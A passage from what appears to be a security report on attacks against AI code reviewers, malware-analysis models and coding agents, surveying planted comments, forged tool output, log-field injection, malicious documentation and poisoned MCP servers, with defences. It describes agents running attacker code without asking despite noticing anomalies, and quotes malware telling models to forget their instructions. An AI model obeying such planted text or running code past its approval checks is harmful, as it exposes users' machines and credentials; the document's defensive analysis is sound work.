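An attacker can arrange the code itself to mislead a model, so removing every comment would not remove all the misleading material. This can work because the model predicts what code does from how it looks, whereas the computer executes every relevant instruction.

One approach adds decoy functions that draw the model's attention away from the vulnerable code. *CoTDeceptor* (2025) cites Flashboom as an attack of this kind. Another approach makes a small but important change to a common routine. A model that recognises the routine may assume that it works in the usual way and overlook the change. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) describes how the model can then believe that a safety check runs when it doesn't, or miss harmful logic that does run.

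CodeCrash gives a rough idea of how much the arrangement of code matters, although its changes were not designed to hide vulnerabilities. For models that answered immediately, rewriting conditions in a more roundabout but equivalent form lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, while adding irrelevant code that never ran lowered it by 6.5 points. Combining both changes with the placeholder names lowered it by 14.0 points, more than any of the three alone. The reasoning models lost less than two points under the same combination. These are averages for general-purpose changes, and an attacker who designs a distraction around one flaw could do better.

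A reassuring comment doesn't affect a static analyser, but the analyser can fail to trace deliberately obfuscated code. *CoTDeceptor* reports evading both static analysers and detectors that reason step by step, and warns that attackers can exploit a detector's visible reasoning. Running the program is a stronger check because a distraction that affects only the reader doesn't change what the program does.

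### Four defences against misleading comments

Thornton tested four automated defences on four of the commercial models, in another 4,646 evaluations. Without any defence, the models detected 92.5% of the flaws in the main adversarial variant.

| Defence | Detection rate | Baseline misses recovered | Model calls per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 17 of 57 (30%) | 1 |
| Review with and without comments and combine the findings | 96.1% | 20 of 57 (35%) | 2 |
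| Flag odd comments and warn the model | 95.1% | 0 of 57 | 1 |
| Add static-analyser findings | 96.9% | 27 of 57 (47%) | 1 |

These figures support a rough ranking at most, because they are inconsistent. Thornton counts 57 baseline misses, but the detection rates reported for the four models imply fewer than 30. Flagging odd comments recovered none of the 57 but appears to have raised detection by more than two points. One possible explanation is that the defence tests covered several adversarial variants, including the easier programs, while the baseline covered only one.

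Thornton advises against removing comments, mainly because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. But DeepSeek also scored 89% on code that had no comments to begin with, and Thornton had already found that the difference between those two rates was not significant. Claude and GPT-5.2 did three to four points better with the comments removed. The stronger objection to removing comments is that in a large project they explain things the model can't see, and this benchmark was poorly suited to measuring that loss. Even accurate comments that pointed out the vulnerability raised detection by three points at most.

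In a two-pass review, the model reviews the code once with comments and once without, and the tool keeps every finding from either pass. A false comment therefore can't remove a finding made in the pass without comments. This requires a second model call and probably produces more false positives, though Thornton did not measure them. Misleading names and decoy functions remain in both passes.

A filter used about 30 text patterns to detect suspicious comments and add a warning to the prompt. It recovered none of the missed vulnerabilities, and Thornton's explanation is that comments had not caused those misses. The filter also has the same weakness as the phrase-blocking filters David C criticises.

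**Adding static-analyser findings.** The harness gave the model the analyser's warnings, with the suspected flaw and its location, and asked it to check them. This defence ranked first on both measures and needed only one model call. However, Thornton had already confirmed that static analysers could detect the flaw in every program, so the test heavily favoured this defence. A real analyser will miss some of the flaws that matter, and a team that already has a correct warning gains little from having a model repeat it.

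Liu and Gao found that the benefit of analyser findings nearly disappeared under harder conditions. They used real C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix, so the models had to recognise safe code as well as vulnerable code. True notes from the researchers' own analyser improved accuracy by about two points, which could have been due to chance.

False notes that a safety check was present lowered some models' vulnerability detection rates by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy. With one DeepSeek model, they raised accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79% because they led the model to look for the check and find it.

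An analyser's warnings are therefore safer to pass to the model than its reassurances. A message such as "this line is safe" can cause the same kind of mistake as a false comment, even without an attacker. A report with no warnings could have a similar effect if the prompt presents it as evidence that the code is clean.

Liu and Gao also tried to make the models more careful. Asking them to treat reassurances as claims to verify produced a gain of 18 points at first, but the gain did not hold up on new data. Checking each note against the code in a separate model call worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, showing one model which notes had failed the check raised its accuracy under false reassurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. All of these tests gave the model one function at a time, so they don't show how an agent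 that can open other files would behave.

### How to choose among them

A static analyser is the sensible starting point for most teams, since many already run one and it adds no model calls. The harness should run the analyser directly and pass its warnings to the model as places to investigate. It should ignore any scan result that appears in the submitted code or its description, because an attacker could have made it up. If the model dismisses a serious warning, a person should still be able to see it, because a misleading comment could lead the model to dismiss a correct warning.

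Two passes make more sense where the analyser has no useful rule, as with many mistakes in authorization logic. Thornton recommends the second pass for code that handles authentication, cryptography or payments. If the tool combines the results by asking a model that can read the comments to decide which findings to keep, the comments can influence the verdict again. The tool should keep findings from both passes until someone has checked them, and the team should allow for the extra false positives.

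When a verdict depends on a safety claim that the model can't check from the files it has, the model should identify the claim, and the harness should either supply the missing code for a separate check or leave the finding open. Liu and Gao's experiment supports checking an analyser's notes separately. Applying the method to comments is a reasonable extension that they did not test, but they cite evidence that keeping uncheckable comments away from the model works better than telling it to distrust them.

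Instructing the model to distrust comments takes almost no effort and may stop some simple attacks, so it is worth doing, but a team should not rely on it for security. A filter for odd comments can give similarly limited help by sending unusual changes to a human reviewer, but passing the filter is no reason to trust a change more.

The choice also depends on who can submit code and how often they can try. In a private project with a small team, ordinary missed flaws may be a bigger problem than deliberate deception, and money spent on a better model or analyser could do more good. A public project has to expect attackers who adapt. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) points out that they can use a project's public review settings to refine their text, while the reviewer has one chance to catch the final version. Hiding the model's explanations would give attackers less feedback, but honest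 contributors need those explanations to fix their code. Attackers may also be able to practise privately on the same product. None of the four defences is strong enough for a clean review to replace the other pre-merge checks on changes from strangers.

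## Malware, binaries and logs written to mislead the model

A compiled program has no comments, but it keeps any text it may need when it runs, such as error messages and web addresses. A decompiler shows these strings inside the reconstructed code, and other tools can list every string in the file. An agent that uses either kind of tool adds the strings to its context window, so the malware's author can write part of what the model reads.

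Scripts are already text, but developers often bundle them with the libraries they use, so a few malicious lines can sit among megabytes of ordinary library code without looking unusual. Outsiders can also get text to a model through log fields they fill in, such as the user-agent string.

A malware analyst can distrust the author's explanations more freely than a code reviewer can, because suspected malware rarely contains honest ones. Besides adding false reassurances, an attacker can stop the model from reading the malicious code or from reporting what it found.

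### A test of false notices and large files

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) compares these two approaches. In March 2026, the company's researchers found a script on Workers, its service for running customers' code, that contained thousands of lines of notices addressed to AI systems in several languages. They then took 100 scripts that they had confirmed as malicious or abusive and scattered false safety notices through them as comments, from one notice to 1,000 or more. Seven models, which Cloudflare did not name, judged the scripts in a total of 18,400 calls. Four were fast and cheap, and three were flagship models.

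Without the notices, the models flagged an average of 67.3% of the scripts. A small number of notices cut one cheap model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. At 1,000 notices, most of the models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. One cheap model's rate rose to 91%, and one flagship model's rose from 67% to 76%. One model flagged 14 percentage points more of the scripts when the notices were in Russian, although the code was the same.

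File size had a much larger effect. The models detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB, with or without notices.

Cloudflare also reports that the notices worked best when they made up less than 1% of a file. Detection averaged 53.3% in that range and reached 99% when notices made up more than a quarter of the file. File size could explain much of this pattern. A few notices make up less than 1% of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models missed most of the largest files anyway. In one size group, adding 20 notices raised detection by 4.9 points.

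The 12% to 18% detection rate for the largest files reflects two kinds of failure. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so none could read a whole file over 3 MB, and the researchers shortened 47 scripts to fit. If the cut removed the malicious code, the model had nothing to detect. Cloudflare says models also missed malicious code that did fit, such as a routine that sent stolen data through Telegram, when thousands of lines of library code surrounded it. It gives no separate rate for this second failure, so the combined rate does not show how often models find malicious code they receive. The test also contained no harmless scripts, so it did not measure false alarms.

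Padding a file with genuine library code can hide more than a false notice can, because the notice gives the model something suspicious to detect and the library code does not. The attacker also doesn't need to know which wording will work on a particular model. Padding can defeat even a model that is never misled by false claims, if the harness drops the important lines or the model gives them too little weight.

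### Strings that mislead reverse-engineering agents

Planted text is more persuasive when it looks like part of the agent's own work. Crawford, Phillips and McClure tested this in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, using an agent that relied on Ghidra, a decompiler from the US National Security Agency. They added strings to four small C programs. Each string imitated a record of the agent's conversation in which the agent noticed an error in the decompiler's output and ran the tool again. The forged result of the second run was decompiled code from a different program.

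The attack exploits the model's reliance on the record of its earlier exchanges. A forged exchange in a tool's output can look like part of that record because both reach the model as text in the same context window.

The researchers used an automated search to refine the wording against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model then misdescribed all four programs. For example, it said that a program that printed a greeting printed Fibonacci numbers, and that a program that created a file if it was missing added two numbers. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, made the same mistakes, although the researchers had not tuned the strings for it. It listed the greeting among the strings the first program printed, but left it out of its conclusion.

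All four programs were tiny and harmless, and Crawford and colleagues did not test the best commercial models. Ghidra also cuts off very long strings, which limits how complicated the false program can be. A person looking at the code would easily notice the planted text, so the attack mainly threatens systems in which nobody checks the code.

In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Crawford and McClure (2026) repeated the attack on 20 programs and tried to catch the strings before they reached the model. The attack worked on all 20 with Qwen3-8B and on 65% with GPT-OSS-120B. A simple search for the markers in the forged conversation produced no false alarms, but it missed every file after a small change to the markers. With the changed markers, 8 of the 20 attacks still worked on Qwen3-8B and 10 on GPT-OSS-120B.

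The researchers then trained a classifier, a small neural network that uses another language model's internal representation of a text to estimate whether the text contains an injection. They tested it on the list of strings in each file and on the decompiled functions. They ran the automated search again, this time looking for strings that would both evade the classifier and mislead Qwen3-8B.

| Text the classifier checked | Flagged before obfuscation | Attacks that evaded the classifier and misled the model |
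|---|---|---|
| List of strings in the file | 20 of 20 programs | 20 of 20 programs |
| Decompiled code | 15 of 24 functions | 13 of 20 programs |

Rewording alone never got an attack past the classifier's check on the strings list. The search succeeded once the researchers stored the planted text in a form that the listing tool left out but the decompiler still displayed, so the model would read text that the classifier had not checked. Running the classifier on the decompiled code did include the planted text in the check, but the classifier missed 9 of the 24 functions even before anyone tried to evade it.

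A detector should therefore check exactly what the model will receive. Even then, an attacker who can practise against it may get through. The search used probability scores from both the classifier and the model, which outsiders usually don't have. The classifier was also trained on only 100 harmless programs and 40 adversarial ones, and about one in six of its alarms on separate test data was false.

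### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Malware authors have been trying similar tricks since at least 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample uploaded to VirusTotal that June. In one of its strings, the author told any model reading it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. This failed against OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished, and Check Point Research could only guess why the author had included the string.

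The security company Koi found that an npm package posing as a popular code-checking plugin contained text claiming its code was legitimate. The package sent the contents of developers' environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to the attacker. It had nearly 17,000 downloads, but these are weak evidence that the text worked, because npm had left the package available after an open-source project identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. Koi does not know whether the text ever fooled a scanner, but its own scanner flagged the package because of the text.

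In June 2026, attackers in a campaign called Hades placed text aimed at AI scanners at the top of their malicious code. The security company Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, according to SC Media. StepSecurity (2026) describes the text as instructions to report the package as clean, whereas OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026) describes it as dangerous weapons-related content meant to make a scanner refuse. The attackers may have used both, since the security company ESET summarises Socket's finding as fake system instructions combined with content that violates AI providers' policies.

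SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a macOS backdoor from the same month that contained 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and a lack of memory, apparently to make an agent conclude that its analysis had failed. The messages imitated the markers a harness might use to separate data from instructions. SentinelOne did not report testing them on a model. It attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea.

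None of these reports documents a case in which the text got an attack past a working scanner. This is only modestly reassuring, because researchers mostly learn about the samples that somebody caught.

### Refusals and full context windows

There is stronger evidence that malware can disrupt AI analysis through refusals than through false claims. Many providers run a separate safety filter over a model's input and output, and the filter can block an answer even when the model has understood the file. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) tested this with a file from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons.

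Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setting Cohen tried. Gemini's filter blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the model sometimes began to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

This was an informal test of one file, and providers often adjust their filters. It still shows that a buyer has to test the complete service, since the same model can behave differently in a chatbot and in an automated pipeline.

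ESET found a similar trick in an attack by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, on a target in Ukraine. The group wrote a request for help building a nuclear weapon as a comment in its script, and the code that followed installed malware. ESET inferred that the attackers expected an AI scanner among the target's defences, but it did not report whether the comment stopped one.

Attackers can also try to fill the context window. ESET describes an npm package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. If a harness shortens long files by keeping only the beginning, the model will receive the repetition and none of the malware.

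Too much text can also stop a model from returning a usable verdict. When a script contained 1,000 or more notices, two of the flagship models in Cloudflare's test sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal. A pipeline that blocks files only when it receives the word "malicious" would let those scripts through.

### Log entries as instructions

There is much less evidence for attacks through logs. The clearest case involves Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs to Google Cloud customers. The security company Tenable (2025) showed that an outsider could put instructions in the user-agent string of a web request, which the customer's system would then log. When the customer's question led the assistant to read that entry, the assistant followed the instructions. The customer would see the planted text only by opening the full details.

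The attacker needed no account on the customer's system but had to wait for someone to ask about the right logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that the researchers used a mock victim. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to Tenable's *The Trifecta*.

Cloud Assist is for cloud administrators, but assistants in security operations centres, where staff monitor an organisation for attacks, read many of the same log fields. A planted entry might cause such an assistant to dismiss a real alert, but Tenable's demonstration gives no success rate for this.

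The volume of log entries may also matter, since an outsider can often create thousands with little effort. A sensible precaution is to have fixed queries select and count the relevant records before the model explains them. The summary should link to the original entries and give the number of records the model did not read.

### Keeping unread code from passing as clean

The harness should record which parts of a file the model received and whether the model returned a complete verdict. If the harness shortened the file, the model refused, or the answer arrived in the wrong format, the harness should record the result as "not analysed", never "clean". Cohen and ESET recommend further checks when a model gives no answer. If the model has found something malicious in part of a file, the harness should keep that finding.

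After a refusal, the harness can try a model from another provider, which might have worked in Cohen's test. If that fails, the file should go to a sandbox or a person, and a build pipeline should not install it in the meantime. Attackers could exploit this delay by submitting many files that models won't read, so operators will need to limit submissions and decide which files to examine first.

Splitting a large file lets the model read all of it, but requires more calls and probably produces more false alarms. It can also separate pieces of code that are dangerous only together, such as one function that collects passwords and another that sends them out. Splitting between functions, and telling the model which functions call each other, reduces this problem.

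Cloudflare recommends separating known library code from the author's own code. The harness should remove a library from the model's input only if it exactly matches an official release, because an attacker can copy a library's name and most of its contents. Shai-Hulud packages do this, keeping the real library code to hide the malware. Bundling software often rewrites libraries, so some genuine copies won't match and the model will still have to read them.

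Removing comments, which Cloudflare also recommends, makes more sense for suspected malware than for ordinary code review. The harness should search the comments before removing them, because text addressed to a scanner is evidence of malice, though not proof, since legitimate AI software also contains prompts. Removing comments won't help with compiled programs, where the planted text is in the strings.

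Signature and behavioural detection should keep running whatever the model concludes. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an analysis explaining that pattern-matching and behavioural rules work despite the forbidden text. Cohen points out that the Shai-Hulud package had warning signs that could be spotted without a model. It was supposed to contain only type definitions, yet it ran code during installation.

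These methods can also miss malware. No static engine on VirusTotal detected the macOS backdoor when SentinelOne published its analysis, and the sample that Check Point Research examined looked for signs of a virtual machine to avoid running in a sandbox. A clean result from one method should therefore not override a warning from another.

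## Code review that ends in running the attacker's code

An agent asked only to review a project will often run part of it. Reading the code can't settle every question, such as whether a suspected overflow crashes the program, so the agent may build the project, run its tests or start a linter (a static analyser that checks code for errors and poor style). All three can execute code written by the project's author, even the linter, because some linters load extensions. The agent may also have to follow the author's setup instructions before it can test anything.

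The user's request rarely rules out running code, because it specifies a result and leaves the method to the agent. An attacker can exploit that freedom by writing documentation that persuades the agent to run a program, supplying a settings file that makes an ordinary analysis tool run one, or sending the agent an instruction through a connected service or plugin. A more sceptical model might resist the documentation, but its scepticism would not protect against the settings file.

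### Documentation that persuades the agent

In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack called Friendly Fire on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographic coordinates, and added a malicious program. The project's documentation described the program as part of a routine security check. They then asked each agent to test the code's security. The agents read the documentation, inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user.

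The attack worked on four releases of Claude Code (2.1.199, 2.1.198, 2.1.196 and the older 2.1.116) running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex 0.142.4 running GPT-5.5. Both products ran on Linux without plugins or custom settings. Claude Code was in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review". In these modes, an AI classifier judges whether actions are safe, replacing many of the approvals a person would otherwise give.

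The agents mistakenly trusted the project's own instructions for checking its security, and ran its code as a result. The documentation did not openly tell them to do anything harmful. In an earlier, cruder attempt, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, planted an instruction telling agents to delete tests and code. AI Now says that Claude Code detected and stopped it, although other agents did not.

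Inspecting the program first did not protect the agents, even when they detected a problem. In some runs Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the official geopy project, and in others Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway. A harness could have acted on the first observation by refusing to run any file missing from the official release.

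Khlaaf and Milanov wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. That suggests a weakness in how these agents work, since a quirk of one model's training would be unlikely to carry over to another company's product. AI Now says only that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success". Without a published success rate, nobody can use the result to rank the models or estimate the risk of a single scan. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker who plants the same files in many projects.

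Khlaaf and Milanov also did not try to escape from a sandbox. They showed that the attacker's code would run, but how much it could reach would depend on the machine. To use the attack in practice, an attacker would have to control or compromise a library. AI Now points out that a pipeline that sends each dependency update to an agent for a security check would then trigger the attack with nobody watching.

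Attackers can use error messages, as well as documentation, to get an agent to run a command. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme. A developer asked Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. The project stopped with an error that named a setup command, and the agent ran the command as routine troubleshooting. A setup script then fetched and executed another command from outside, which the agent never saw, and this gave the attacker interactive control of the machine with the developer's permissions. The developer had asked for a working installation, not a review, but an agent that reproduces vulnerabilities also has to install projects.

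This attack uses a script in the repository that downloads text and runs it. A fixed rule can flag that behaviour whatever the text turns out to be, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they say that no scanner could catch the attack because the malicious command never appears in the repository. Their demonstration does defeat a scanner that looks only for known malicious code, and it lets the attacker change the command later without touching the repository.

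### An analysis tool that loads the project's own settings

The CodeRabbit service posts a model's review comments on pull requests and runs dozens of conventional analysis tools on the changed code. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) explains how researchers at Kudelski Security ran their own code on the service's production server through one of those tools, a Ruby analyser called Rubocop. A project's settings file can make Rubocop load extra code, and CodeRabbit let Rubocop read that file from the pull request. The attacker needed only a free trial account and a pull request large enough to trigger the tool.

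CodeRabbit let the author of the code under review configure the program that reviewed it. The attack did not have to deceive the model, which reviewed the malicious pull request correctly and posted a warning about a critical security risk while the attacker's code was running on CodeRabbit's server.

The server's environment variables included API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, a database password and the private key that CodeRabbit used to access GitHub. Amiet says this key gave read and write access to a million repositories, including private ones. That figure is CodeRabbit's count of the repositories it reviews, and Amiet acknowledges that it probably includes some on other platforms, which the key would not open. He tried the key on only a few installations to avoid disrupting the service. The exposure was still very large, because customers had installed the GitHub app more than 80,000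 times.

CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox but had deployed Rubocop outside it by mistake, according to the company's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025). It disabled Rubocop within an hour of confirming the report, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. Its own investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. The company has since added an automatic check that stops any service from being deployed outside the sandbox.

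Amiet thinks blocking every way that dozens of changing tools might run code is hopeless. He advises operators to assume that a tool will run hostile code, and to give it no secrets and only the network access it needs.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in Claude Code Action, its software for running Claude Code on GitHub pull requests. Before version 1.0.74, it read a list of MCP servers from the proposed change and enabled all of them, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*. An outsider could therefore run code on the machine and steal its secrets once a privileged user or an automatic trigger started the agent.

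A reviewing system can load a project's settings from the main branch, where the maintainers control them. Ignoring the settings would produce needless warnings, because maintainers use them to exclude files such as generated code. Even settings from the main branch should not give the tool access to secrets, because an attacker could take over a maintainer's account.

### Instructions from a connected service or plugin

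Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, has to accept reports from visitors' browsers, so a website that uses it publishes an identifier in its code that lets anyone submit a report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker could use this identifier to submit a false report with a suggested fix. When a developer asks an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, mistakes the fix for Sentry's own advice, and runs it with the developer's permissions.

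Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose published identifiers could be used to submit a false report. This is an upper limit on how many in that sample were at risk, because the attack also needs an agent that reads the reports and can run commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports an 85% success rate and more than 100 confirmed real-world targets. Tenet itself says that over 100 agents acted on false reports in controlled testing. These may be different measurements, so it is unclear how many attempts the 85% refers to. Some agents obeyed the false report even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

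According to CPO Magazine, Sentry told the researchers that it could not fix the root cause and that only software placed between its service and the agent would help. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, concludes that the attack can now be caught only in the agent while it runs. A team can also avoid the problem more simply by giving an agent that reads error reports no shell, so that it can propose fixes but not run them.

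A connected tool can also be hostile itself. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, points out that a tool's description enters the context window as soon as the agent lists its tools, before it makes any call that a person could refuse. The publisher of a remote server can also change it after approval, so a local server pinned to a fixed version is safer. Pins can still fail. *Plugin4Shell*, from the security vendor AIR, reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one even when the plugin was pinned.

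Ox Security, another vendor, published counts of such tools in November 2026. It analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, which are sets of written instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. Infosecurity Magazine reports these shares of the components that Ox flagged:

| Finding | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions | 22% | 26% |
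| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Ox also found that 44% of the skills told the agent to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of these instructions. The percentages describe components that Ox already considered suspicious, so they don't show how likely a typical server or skill is to be hostile.

Vendors' counts also vary with what they include. Snyk, which also sells security tools, found at least one flaw in 1,467 of the skills it scanned (36.82%). It counted many kinds of carelessness as flaws, and human reviewers confirmed only 76 malicious payloads. A buyer may find more use in one of Ox's less prominent findings, that 82% of the MCP servers were malicious from the first version Ox observed. Pinning a version or watching for changes would not have exposed them.

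### Approval by a person, a classifier or fixed rules

Before an agent runs a command, the harness can ask a person, ask a classifier or apply fixed rules.

| Who or what decides | What it can stop | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Commands that look wrong to someone who understands the task | Long tasks keep stopping for an answer | The command looks routine, or the person no longer reads the requests |
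| A classifier | Commands that look dangerous, with few interruptions | Nobody can be sure what it will allow | The attacker's material makes the command look safe |
| Fixed rules | Anything outside the permitted set, however persuasive the text | They block useful work that nobody planned for | A permitted command does more than the rule's author expected |

Human approval might not have stopped the attacks on Claude Code and Codex, because the approval request would have shown the project's own security checker in one case and a documented setup command in the other. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show everything a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything they fetch. Reviewers would learn far more but also have far more to read. The harness would also have to run exactly the text it displayed, because the attacker could change the fetched content between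 approval and execution.

Frequent requests make careful reading less likely. Anthropic calls this "prompt fatigue" and introduced auto-mode partly because users of the cautious settings "can't kick off a large task and walk away". AI Now also cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, and expects tired or inexpert reviewers to approve attacks like its own. This is plausible, but AI Now did not test it on people.

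The reviewer's screen may also show false information. Island, another vendor, found that 0.8% of MCP servers returned output containing hidden control codes that can change what a terminal displays. A harness should remove these codes before showing anyone a request.

The classifier modes are probably safer than letting the agent run everything, as Anthropic and OpenAI say. But the classifier still judges commands partly from material the attacker supplied, and Friendly Fire got past the safeguards in both products. Some commands may also run without being classified, since Codex's auto-review evaluates only requests that would otherwise pause for a person.

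Fixed rules have the advantage that an attacker's text can't change them. A rule against running any file from the folder under review would have stopped Friendly Fire, whatever claims were in the documentation. But a rule that permits a command by name can permit too much. CodeRabbit intended to run Rubocop, which then ran the attacker's code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw that let a hijacked agent leak API keys through domain-name lookups without asking the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025.

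Fixed rules are therefore the best starting point for reviewing strangers' code. They should limit which commands a process can start and which files and networks it can reach, so that the agent can read freely without asking for approval. A person should decide whether to run the project, because they can think properly about a single question, and it should run in a sandbox without credentials. A classifier can catch some mistakes within those limits, but it should not be able to widen them.

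### Should an agent that can run code read untrusted material?

AI Now advises organisations with safety-critical operations not to let any agent read untrusted data if that agent can run arbitrary code or reach a security-critical environment. The same advice applies to agents whose output enters an automated pipeline without being sanitised, or informs security and safety decisions. AI Now also discourages relying on human approval where staff are rushed. It doesn't consider sandboxes a sufficient safeguard, because they have flaws of their own, including two that researchers disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026.

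Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented on Friendly Fire by the time of publication, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. AI Now contacted both companies, although it says the attack falls outside their policies for reporting vulnerabilities. Roey Eliyahu, head of the security company Salt Security, agreed with AI Now that the weakness is structural and that no patch to the models will remove it.

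Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts this diagnosis but rejects the conclusion that agents are unfit for defensive work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames designs in which one process handles untrusted data, can run commands and can access a sensitive environment, with only a classifier as protection. He recommends separating these capabilities and controlling more strictly what the agent can do while it runs. He also warns that a more capable model may carry out an attacker's instruction more effectively.

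The CodeRabbit case supports Mahammadli. If Rubocop had run inside the sandbox, without access to secrets, the same pull request would still have run code, but that code would have had much less to steal. An attacker might escape from a sandbox, as AI Now says, but would need a second vulnerability to do it. Friendly Fire did not test how hard it would be to find one in a well-isolated system.

AI Now's advice is sound for an agent with a shell on a developer's laptop or a build server that holds credentials, but the last condition goes much further than AI Now's experiment supports. Any security scanner informs security decisions, so the condition would rule out even a model that can only read code and return a label. Such a model can give a wrong verdict but cannot run the attacker's program. An organisation that operates a power station might reasonably accept the stricter rule, but most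 others can separate reading code from running it instead.

### How a compromise would show in logs

A successful attack may leave no forbidden action in the logs. Tenet says existing security controls miss its attack because every step is authorised. In the 0DIN demonstration, the developer's terminal showed two lines of ordinary setup output, and network monitoring would have recorded a routine domain-name lookup.

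An attack is easier to recognize from the sequence of events than from any single log entry. The agent reads a project's documentation or a reply from an outside service, then runs a program, and a process started by that program contacts an unfamiliar address. To see this sequence, an operator needs a single record of the agent's tool calls, the processes they start and their outbound connections. The attacker's code may be able to alter files on the machine where it runs, so the harness should continuously send the record to a different machine.

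The clearest warning sign is a process running a program from the folder under review. If an agent has read-only permission, this should never happen, so an alert for it should produce few false alarms. If the agent also runs tests, the alert will go off during most reviews. Running tests in a separate stage keeps the alert useful.

Finding the text that caused an action is harder. The vendor Noma Security notes that defenders can log the data going to and from an MCP tool and see when an agent loads a skill, but they have to guess whether one of the skill's instructions led to a later action (Help Net Security, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, 2026). Keeping the full prompt, including the version of every skill and tool description in it, at least lets an investigator see what the agent had read.

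The agent's final report is poor evidence that nothing happened, because an agent that mistook a malicious program for a security check may describe it as one. If the report does warn about code that sends secrets out, the operator should check whether any part of the pipeline ran that code, because CodeRabbit's model correctly flagged code that was attacking CodeRabbit at the time.

An attack can also outlast the session. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Tenet's researchers found ways to leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools. An investigator should compare all three with clean copies before anyone restarts the agent. The operator should also replace every credential the process could reach, even if the logs don't show that anyone read it.

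## Review agents in build pipelines: secrets, permissions and hand-offs

In a hosted build pipeline, an attacker can start the agent, whereas on a developer's own machine somebody has to ask the agent to look at the hostile project. GitHub Actions runs workflows in response to repository events such as someone opening an issue, proposing a change or posting a comment, and on a public project strangers can do all three. The agent may then hold the project's credentials while it reads what the stranger wrote.

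### How a stranger starts the agent

A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the steps to run and the events that start them. When one of those events occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, and creates a token that lets the job read or change the repository. It also supplies any secrets the file references. For a review agent, these usually include a key for the model's API and may include cloud or publishing credentials. One step then launches the harness, which puts the title and description of the issue or pull request into the prompt. When the event is a newly opened issue, all of this happens without anyone at the project taking action.

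Secrets often reach the job as environment variables, which a program normally passes on to every program it starts. Unless the harness removes them, any command the agent runs can read the API key to which the agent's model usage is billed.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by outsiders' pull requests, but not from workflows that start when someone opens an issue. An issue brings no code with it, so GitHub runs the maintainers' own workflow file with the secrets that file requests, and only the issue's text can be hostile. A team that has carefully checked its pull request triggers can therefore still have an exposed agent sorting its issues. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that the security company Aikido found AI tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others regularly put untrusted text into development workflows.

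### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), which describes an attack that made three agents on GitHub leak credentials. "Comment and control" is a play on "command and control", the term for the servers that attackers use to direct hijacked computers. In this attack, GitHub carried both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's agent, then tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

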